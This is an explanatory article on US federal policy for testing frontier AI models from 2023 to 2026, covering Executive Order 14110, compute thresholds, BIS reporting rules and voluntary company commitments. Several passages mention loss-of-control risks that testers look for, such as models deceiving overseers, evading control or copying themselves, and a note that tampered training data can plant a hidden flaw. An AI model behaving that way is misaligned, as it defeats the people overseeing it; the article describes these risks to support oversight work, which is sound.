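# US Executive-Branch Policy on Frontier AI Model Testing, 2023 to 2026

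## What federal testing policy is and how a president makes it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Federal testing policy consists of the steps US presidents and agencies have taken to learn whether such models can do dangerous things, preferably before their developers release them. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump made this policy by executive action between 2023 and 2026, and Congress passed no law requiring the tests. Some of their measures were requests for promises from companies, and at least one forced a company to suspend access to a model.

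### What the tests look for

Most government testing concerns a few dangers. In cybersecurity, testers ask whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In biology and chemistry, they ask whether it can help an untrained person make a weapon. They also look for signs that people could lose control of a model, such as an ability to deceive its overseers or copy itself to other computers. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the first presidential order to deal with frontier models at length, included all of these dangers, along with radiological and nuclear weapons.

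The cheapest test is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of problems that software puts to the model and then marks. Anyone can repeat it, but a high mark on written questions leaves open what a person could actually do with the answers. Methods are also young. When the federal testing center asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmarks in early 2026, it described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the center.)

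Red-teaming is more open-ended. People make structured attempts to elicit harmful or unintended behavior from a model to find its flaws. They often work with the developer, and they may need a special version of the model because a public chatbot refuses many dangerous requests. A tester who sees only refusals learns about the safeguards but little about what the model can do without them. Developers therefore frequently give the government versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

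An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what a person can do. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers recruited Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no hands-on laboratory experience. The participants had to insert a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, induce the bacteria to produce a marker peptide, and confirm the result with a mass spectrometer. The researchers recorded which stages participants completed and how they used the AI system, the internet and the equipment.

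Such a task substitutes ordinary molecular biology for more dangerous work, so nobody has to handle a weapon to run the study. Someone must then judge how far success with *E. coli* carries over to a dangerous pathogen. Federal guidance on the method was still at an early stage in late 2026. On November 24, the center opened an initial draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until February 22. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration had by then substituted for "artificial intelligence".

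Loss of control is harder to test directly, so testers break it into component skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, does this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with tasks that cover basic precursor skills, simplified versions of AI research, and simplified self-replication, in which a model tries to spread copies of itself across computers. The institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023 and found performance in some areas doubling every eight months, a pace that makes a test of last year's model a poor guide to this year's.

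Testing a model before release gives a government time to act on the results. If a model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software, the people who maintain that software need time to fix them before attackers find them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, gives a similar rationale for the voluntary review Trump set up in June 2026: agencies can probe a model for offensive and defensive uses while few people have access to it. Testing before release also matters because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot recall the copies. Governments also hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyber operations that a company's own testers may lack.

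Early access also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details stored in federal systems could attract attackers, and that a review may be too short to find the risks. Participating companies may also face probing questions about their training data and model design.

### The instruments a president can use

An executive order is a president's written directive to federal agencies. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, but the practice goes back to George Washington and lawyers accept it as part of the office (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). To have legal effect, an order must draw on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it.

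An executive order directs federal agencies, and it applies to a company only through a statute, a contract or the company's consent. Richards quotes a 1957 House committee study that found executive orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". Biden's 2023 order is an example. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). The order's best-known requirement for companies, that they report test results, depended on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president require information from industry.

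A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to the defense, intelligence and related agencies. Its title makes little legal difference because, in the Justice Department's view, which Richards cites, a directive's effect depends on its substance. One practical difference is that a president need not publish every memorandum and can classify parts of one.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issues its own memoranda directing agencies on how to use and buy technology, including AI. These requirements apply to vendors through the terms of federal contracts, so a company that sells nothing to the government does not have to follow them.

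An action plan is a published list of what an administration intends to do. It creates no new legal power, so agencies must carry it out with the authority and money they already have. It can still change what a small agency works on. According to NIST, Trump used the 2025 AI Action Plan to assign the testing center to collaborate with leading American developers.

An agency rule can bind companies directly. The agency needs authority from Congress, and it usually publishes a draft and considers public comments before making the rule final, so a rule takes longer to write or remove than an order. Opponents can also challenge a rule in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies operate, courts can review what an agency does to implement a president's order, but not the president's own acts.

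In a voluntary agreement, a company consents to something the government may have no power to demand, such as access to an unreleased model. These agreements can have detailed terms and produce real cooperation, but they depend on the company's willingness to take part. The accord that Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed in September 2026 is among the loosest. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

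In an export-control letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, tells a particular company that it needs a license before it sends a particular item or technology abroad. BIS can do this without the company's agreement and without first writing a general rule.

### Five questions about any measure

The title of a document is a weak guide to its force. An order may contain little except requests, and a letter may stop a product. Five questions give a better reading:

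- Whom does the measure command?
- What law backs it?
- What does refusal cost?
- Did anyone carry it out?
- How easily can someone undo it?

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists them. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming before major releases, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, and self-replication. They also promised to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, and to publish reports that included their safety evaluations. The other pledges were to protect model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated content, research social harms,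 and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Most of the companies already ran their own red-team exercises, but KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* noted that the pledges marked the first time all of them had committed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

The commitments that seven companies made were not legally binding. Their pledges about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they covered no model then on the market. The wording also left it unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each later release. On the second reading, the pledges would not have required a company to red-team a new model that was only the second-best in the world. When eight more companies joined in September, the White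 House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

No statute backed the pledges. The White House presented them as a first step toward "binding obligations" and acknowledged that managing the risks would require new laws and enforcement. The companies intended to follow the pledges until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect.

A company that refused to sign lost some goodwill and perhaps got some bad press. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out that the commitments, on the day they were announced, did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Apple did not sign until July 2024 and faced no penalty for the year it stayed out.

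The hardest of the five questions to answer is whether the companies did what they promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company does external red-teaming, and searched for evidence in what the 16 eventual signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

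These scores measure public evidence rather than conduct. A company with excellent security and a policy of not discussing it would get a zero, yet the companies had not promised to publish proof except in the pledge on public reporting. Apple had also been a signatory for only about five months. Nor does a high score show that the pledge changed anything, because White House officials conceded in 2023 that some companies were already doing some of what they pledged. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this uncertainty to the design of the pledges, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public how they were doing.

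A president cannot revoke the voluntary commitments, because the signatories made them. When Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order in January 2025, the commitments remained in place, as Wang and colleagues observe. That durability means little on its own, because any signatory could stop complying without permission or notice. But the commitments helped lead to firmer agreements. When the government's new testing institute announced its first agreements with developers in August 2024, NIST (2024) described that work as building on both the 2023 order and the voluntary commitments.

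### The agencies involved

The Commerce Department is central to most of this history. It contains BIS, which can survey industry and restrict exports, and NIST, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. NIST's testing center has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a related order of September 29, 2026, in which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

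The center is the main point of contact for companies and leads unclassified evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center focuses on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples omit loss of control, which Biden's order had included.

Other agencies supply expertise that NIST lacks. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and the 2023 White House order told it to build tools to test for threats including nuclear, biological and chemical ones. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, has a leading role in the classified tests planned in June 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security,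 helps protect civilian government networks and services such as power and water. Treasury's role began in 2026, when Trump put it in charge of a clearinghouse for information on AI-related software flaws. Specialists from several agencies meet in the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the testing center convenes.

Within the White House, OMB writes the purchasing memoranda, the National Security Council coordinates security policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on research and technology, and the National Cyber Director handles cybersecurity strategy. The division of work between these offices and Commerce has shifted. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the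 National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, about six months earlier to help manage the testing center.

### Timeline of the measures

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join the commitments |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | Commerce announces the AI Safety Institute |
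| August 29, 2024 | AISI announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| September 2024 | BIS proposes a reporting rule for developers of advanced models |
| October 2024 | Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25 |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 |
| April 2025 | OMB issues new memoranda on federal use and purchase of AI |
| June 2025 | Lutnick re-establishes AISI as CAISI |
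| July 2025 | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan |
| December 2025 | OMB issues a memorandum on buying language models |
| May 5, 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary review before release |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25 |
| By July 9, 2026 | The administration requires Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model |
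| September 29, 2026 | Trump and AI company leaders sign an accord on internal controls and outside audits |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |

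## Which models were covered: the 2023 definition and compute threshold

Section 3(k) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what the model can do. Section 4.2(b) sets numerical cut-offs for the amount of computation used in training, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. These cut-offs determined which developers had to report test results to the government, but they matched the definition only roughly.

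### The definition

"Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.

Four parts of the definition require that the model be trained on broad data, "generally" use self-supervision, have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Self-supervision means that the model learns by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word in a sentence, without people labeling the examples. A chess program does not meet these conditions however well it plays, and neither does a system that only reads X-rays. The wording is imprecise, since "tens of billions" sets no exact minimum and "generally" allows exceptions.

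The fifth part concerns danger. The model must perform at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone must be able to modify it easily so that it does. The order gives three examples:

- The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
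- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets.
- It permits the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The list of examples begins with "such as", so a model could also qualify by posing some other serious risk. The weapons and cyber examples are narrow. They would not cover a model that saves a trained virologist some time but doesn't help a novice, or one that can break into only a single obscure program. The example about human control has no similar limit on severity and does not specify how much deception would be enough, or in what setting.

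Two further phrases make the definition harder for developers to avoid. A model counts if someone could "easily" modify it to become dangerous, which matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. The order does not define "easily". A model also counts even if its developer supplies it with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses, such as training it to refuse questions about nerve agents.

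This definition describes the government's concerns well, but it is a poor rule for deciding who must file a report, because a company cannot know whether a model has these abilities until it has trained and tested it. Biden wanted reports earlier than that. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures and red-team results if they were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to develop them. The term "potential" therefore needed a definition that companies could apply in advance.

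### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Secretary to define and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary defined them, the reporting duty applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

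For models that learn primarily from biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the cut-off was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference. Presumably the drafters thought that a specialized biological model could become dangerous at a much smaller size than a general chatbot.

This lower cut-off does not fit the definition well. Training a model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion units of genetic sequence takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the cut-off. But the model has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model, and a model that handles only DNA is hardly applicable across a wide range of contexts. Section 4.2(b) applies the cut-off to "any model", so on a literal reading the developer had to report anyway, though its lawyers could argue that the duty covers only companies working on potential dual-use foundation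 models. The opposite mismatch is more worrying for safety. A general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could show all three of the listed dangers, and the interim rule would not have required a report on it.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement applied to clusters that were housed in a single datacenter, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The government would have learned from these reports who was able to train a very large model, whether or not they planned to.

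The order also told Commerce to propose a rule under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models that could help with malicious hacking. Until Commerce defined those models, the order used the same figures as for the main reporting duty, but a model qualified only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the hardware test. Either condition was enough to trigger the main reporting duty.

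In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the 10^26 compute threshold but changed most of the other terms.

| Condition | 2023 order | BIS proposal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
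| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single datacenter | No such condition |

The faster network requirement would have excluded some clusters. Dropping the single-datacenter condition would have added others, because a company could no longer stay below the threshold by spreading its machines over several buildings and joining them with fast links. "Without sparsity" means that BIS wanted a chip's ordinary speed, not the higher speed its maker may quote if the chip can skip zeros in a calculation.

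The proposal would also have covered only training runs by US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A foreign company that trained a model abroad would not have had to report it, however large the model was.

### Working out whether a model is over the line

A developer can estimate the computation in a training run from two numbers, the size of the model and the amount of data:

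operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training. The model first makes a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The computer then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

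Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so its developer would have had nothing to report about it under the 10^26 test. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes out above the line:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The 2023 order did not specify whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. If the pair counts as one, the trillion-parameter run falls to 6 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. BIS addressed this ambiguity in its Federal Register proposal with a note that the pair counts as two, in line with industry practice.

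In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters process each token, so the formula should include only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure for a model that uses them all.

The formula is also meant for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. BIS defined training to include this later work but did not say clearly whether a developer had to add the stages together. If pretraining took 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning another 4 × 10^25, the total would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would exceed it alone. BIS's phrase "any AI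 model training run" could refer to the combined total or to each stage separately.

The cluster threshold takes a similar calculation. If one chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, a cluster needs 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent use, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and

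10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A cluster at the hardware threshold could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster with a tenth as many chips could train the same model in about 290 days. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

### Whether any model had crossed it by January 2025

In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 tally by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. BIS also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

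It is odd that BIS gave a range starting at zero, since it had sent a mandatory survey to the likely companies eight months earlier. Federal law treats answers to such surveys as confidential, so BIS may have known more than it published. It did not name any model that had exceeded the threshold. "Virtually all" allows for an exception or two, and the estimate covers only models in use. It therefore excludes models still in training in September 2024 and those released between then and January 2025, when Trump rescinded the order.

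Few models, and possibly none, were probably over the threshold while the order was in force. The threshold was still useful because the duty extended to planned training. BIS proposed that companies report any qualifying run they expected to begin within six months. A threshold just above existing models would have covered the next generation without covering them.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

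The best argument for a threshold based on computation, or "compute", is that it can be applied before training starts. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take because it has to book and pay for the chips, but it cannot know in advance whether the finished model will help a novice make a pathogen. The threshold lets the government ask about security while the company can still improve it, and prepare tests before the model exists.

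The threshold also excluded almost everyone else. A university laboratory or a start-up that adapts another developer's model uses far fewer than 10^26 operations, and it can show this with a simple calculation instead of an expensive evaluation. BIS used this reasoning when it certified that its rule would have no significant effect on small businesses.

Supporters of a compute threshold treat training compute as a proxy for danger. Other things being equal, more training makes a model more capable, and a more capable model is more likely to have dangerous abilities. Critics point out that the other factors also change.

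One reason is that researchers keep finding better ways to train models. A developer can then reach the same ability with less computation, so the danger associated with a fixed threshold grows each year. Keeping up with better algorithms would mean lowering the threshold. BIS expected to revise its figures, but its notice suggests that it was thinking of raising them. The agency thought that more companies would reach the thresholds as the technology advanced, and that updates might limit how many of them had to report.

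Some of these improvements help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In a hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work like this, laboratories with little computing power gain less from them, and compute remains a better guide to who can build a dangerous model than one would expect from the pace of progress alone. But this does not make a fixed threshold more reliable, because developers just under 10^26 operations are large enough to get most of the benefit.

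The threshold can also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. The student gains some of the stronger model's abilities with relatively little computation. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of such data takes about 3 × 10^24 operations, 3 percent of the threshold. That figure excludes the computation used to train the stronger model, and neither the 2023 order nor the BIS proposal told developers to add it.

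Developers and users can also improve a model's answers by using more computation after training. Reasoning models, for example, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model that writes a million tokens on one hard problem uses about 2 × 10^18 operations. That is one fifty-millionth of the training threshold, and none of it counts toward it.

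Evidence suggests that this shift mattered but does not isolate the effect of thinking longer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its combined index of model ability to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were emerging and laboratories were turning to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. A well-drafted compute threshold would count reinforcement learning, which happens during training, but not the long chains of steps that it teaches a model to write.

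### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

For years this argument depended on outsiders' guesses about how much computation companies used. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They include systems that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

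*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on X by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes training after the first stage. Defenders of the threshold therefore cannot argue that the figure leaves out reinforcement learning.

So if Biden's interim threshold had still been in force in 2026, most new Claude models, including some of the most capable models in the world, would have fallen below it. The threshold, which BIS placed above virtually every model in use in 2024, would also have been above many far stronger models two years later. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that danger begins at 10^26, and it is the best evidence yet for the objection about algorithms. But the evidence comes from one company, and it does not test the objections about distillation or computation at run time.

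"Most" also allows for exceptions, and those might be the most important models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also speculates that if the first version of Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26. In that case, a model could be well over a 10^26 threshold while a later, equally capable model is right at it.

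Under the BIS proposal, a company would have had to notify the agency of a training run above 10^26 operations, and BIS would then have sent it questions about its "dual-use foundation models". The proposal defined that term by ability, with no compute figure, so one large run might have allowed BIS to ask about the company's smaller models too. But BIS also described the requirements as applying to models that met its technical conditions, so a company would have had grounds to object.

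The disclosure also makes it harder to set a better threshold from outside the companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), published two days before Kaplan's article, put leading models at about 10^27 operations. Other companies' models may well use that much, but Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. A government that relied on them would tend to set its threshold too high and miss models it meant to cover. Requiring companies to report their figures, including companies below the threshold, would avoid this.

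Lowering the threshold is the obvious fix, but it gives up part of what made compute attractive. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on November 30, 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10^25. According to EconoTimes, he argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller firms and independent developers, while rich laboratories could absorb them. By the formula above, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would exceed that threshold, and so would the 405-billion-parameter model that fell well short of 10^26. How much this matters depends on what a covered company has to do, since months of testing are a much larger burden than a quarterly email about planned training.

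A threshold could also be based on a measurement of the model instead of the computation used to train it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, but it doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training. Radar Digital reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but a lower index score, 137 compared with 149. The comparison between models is rough because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test settings. In his response to Pachocki,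 Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, with its own safety risks.

Anthropic prefers to combine several measures: what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI it does. Trump's June 2026 order also switched to measuring capability, with a classified threshold for cyber skills. Such measures reflect the dangers in section 3(k) much more closely than a count of operations does. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it is covered, which is the difficulty that led to the use of an operation count.

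## Collecting companies' test results under the 2023 order

In section 4.2(a) of the order, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies above the compute threshold to report information about their models, including the results of their own safety tests. Companies did not have to hand over the models themselves. The Secretary had 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the requirement, and companies did not have to report anything until the Secretary did so.

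### What companies had to report

The White House order required companies developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models to continually supply "information, reports, or records" on three subjects.

A company had to describe its current and planned training activities, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated threats. These threats include sabotage as well as theft, since an intruder who can alter the training data may be able to plant a hidden flaw in the model. The company also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how it protected them. The owner and the possessor can differ, for example when a developer keeps its weights in another firm's datacenter.

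Third, the company had to report how its finished models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". It also had to describe any steps it had taken to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved a model's results on those tests.

NIST had 270 days to write that guidance, but the reporting was supposed to start after 90. To cover the gap, the order included an interim rule. Until the guidance existed, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four topics:

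- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation

This list is narrower than the order's definition of a dangerous model. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it mentions self-replication but not deception of human overseers. A company that had tested whether its model could help make a nerve agent could have argued that it did not yet have to report the results. But the word "include" makes the list a minimum, so Commerce could have asked for more.

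### Whether companies had to run any tests

Officials often described the duty as a requirement to test. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that the order used the Defense Production Act to "make sure they're actually doing the safety tests". In its October 2023 fact sheet, quoted in The CyberWire's *Red teaming and standards development in President Biden's AI executive order*, the White House said that developers would have to share "the results of all red-team safety tests" and that the measures would ensure systems were safe "before companies make them public".

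The order itself probably required companies only to report tests and left them free to decide whether to run them. The interim rule covers "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had conducted none had no results to send. The main rule, for the period after NIST's guidance, is a little less clear. Companies had to report a model's performance in red-team testing, and a government lawyer could argue that they couldn't do so without first running the test. But the requirement is still to "provide" information. The section on NIST's guidance also suggests that testing was optional, because Biden asked for guidelines "to enable" developers to conduct red-teaming but did not instruct them to do so.

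The order also did not require a company to fix the problems it found or to wait for the government's reaction before releasing a model. The company had to describe "any" safety measures it had taken, so it could truthfully have reported that it had taken none.

This arrangement gave companies some reason to avoid testing, since they had to report worrying results to the government and an untested model would produce none. The incentive was probably weak in practice. The large developers had already promised in July 2023 to red-team their major releases, and many published accounts of the tests, so a blank answer from one of them would have stood out.

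The order defined "red-teaming" as a search for flaws and vulnerabilities, which left further room for argument. A study of whether a chatbot helps novices do better at laboratory work might count, but a company could argue that it measures a capability rather than looking for a flaw. The interim rule applied to testing "the company has conducted", so it arguably did not cover tests that outside bodies ran on their own initiative.

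### Guidance that stayed in draft

On July 26, 2024, the last day of the 270-day period, NIST released a draft on managing the risk that people will misuse dual-use foundation models. The law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) lists the draft among that day's publications and gives September 9 as the comment deadline. Buchanan had said in June that officials would base their questions to companies on the July guidance, which he expected to cover tests for biological weapons risk and the red-teaming process.

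NIST did not finish the document while the order was in force. It issued a second draft in January 2025 after comments from more than 70 experts, adding an appendix on ways to evaluate models. NIST described the contents as "voluntary best practices". Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* dates the start of the second consultation to January 15, five days before Trump rescinded the order, and listed no final version as of December 2025.

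The interim list of four topics therefore probably applied for as long as the order was in force. The government could have claimed that a published draft counted as guidance, since the order did not say "final", but that might have let companies report less. Once guidance existed, the duty applied to testing "based on" it. Because the guidance was voluntary, a company could have used its own methods and argued that it did not have to report the results.

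### The January 2024 survey

The Defense Production Act gives the president power to demand information. An earlier executive order had delegated that power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. The agency has long used it to send compulsory questionnaires to defense-related industries. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a questionnaire to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

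Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan the same day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). A tracker of the order by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and two partner groups quotes her as saying that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data "so we can review it".

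The order called for information on an ongoing basis, which a single questionnaire could not provide because it collects only what a company knows and plans on the day it answers. BIS called the questionnaire a "pilot survey" in its September 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*. BIS mentions only this survey in its later documents.

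BIS's survey regulations require anyone who receives a survey to return a complete answer by the date in the cover letter, and extensions generally last no more than two weeks. A company that gives only aggregate figures when BIS has asked for specifics has not complied. A private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering. But BIS may exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, which could matter because some new AI laboratories are well funded.

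Using a survey for this purpose also had a weakness, because the regulations bind only people who receive one. A developer that BIS had failed to identify got no letter and so had no duty to come forward.

### The quarterly rule BIS proposed

BIS tried to fix both problems with the rule it proposed in September 2024. Companies with a training run or computing cluster over the technical thresholds would have had to identify themselves every three months. The procedure in the Federal Register notice starts with an email.

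| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company notifies BIS of current activities and those planned for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| The company answers the questions BIS sends in reply | 30 days |
| The company corrects an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days, repeated until complete |
| The company answers requests for clarification | 7 days, unless BIS grants more time |
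| A company with nothing more to report confirms that | Each quarter for seven quarters |

The last step would have kept companies reporting to BIS between large training runs. For example, a company that notified BIS in April 2025 and then did nothing else that qualified would have had to send a short confirmation every quarter until January 2027.

BIS's proposal lists four topics that its questions had to cover, though BIS did not publish the questions. Three come from the order: training and its protection, the weights and their protection, and red-team results with any mitigations. BIS dropped the order's condition that the red-team tests be based on NIST's guidance, so it would no longer have mattered that the guidance was unfinished. BIS added the fourth topic, "other information" on the safety and reliability of models or on activities and risks that raise national security concerns.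 The notice lists this topic among the things the order "mandates", but section 4.2(a) does not include it. The topic would have let BIS ask about chemical weapons, deception or almost anything else relevant to safety.

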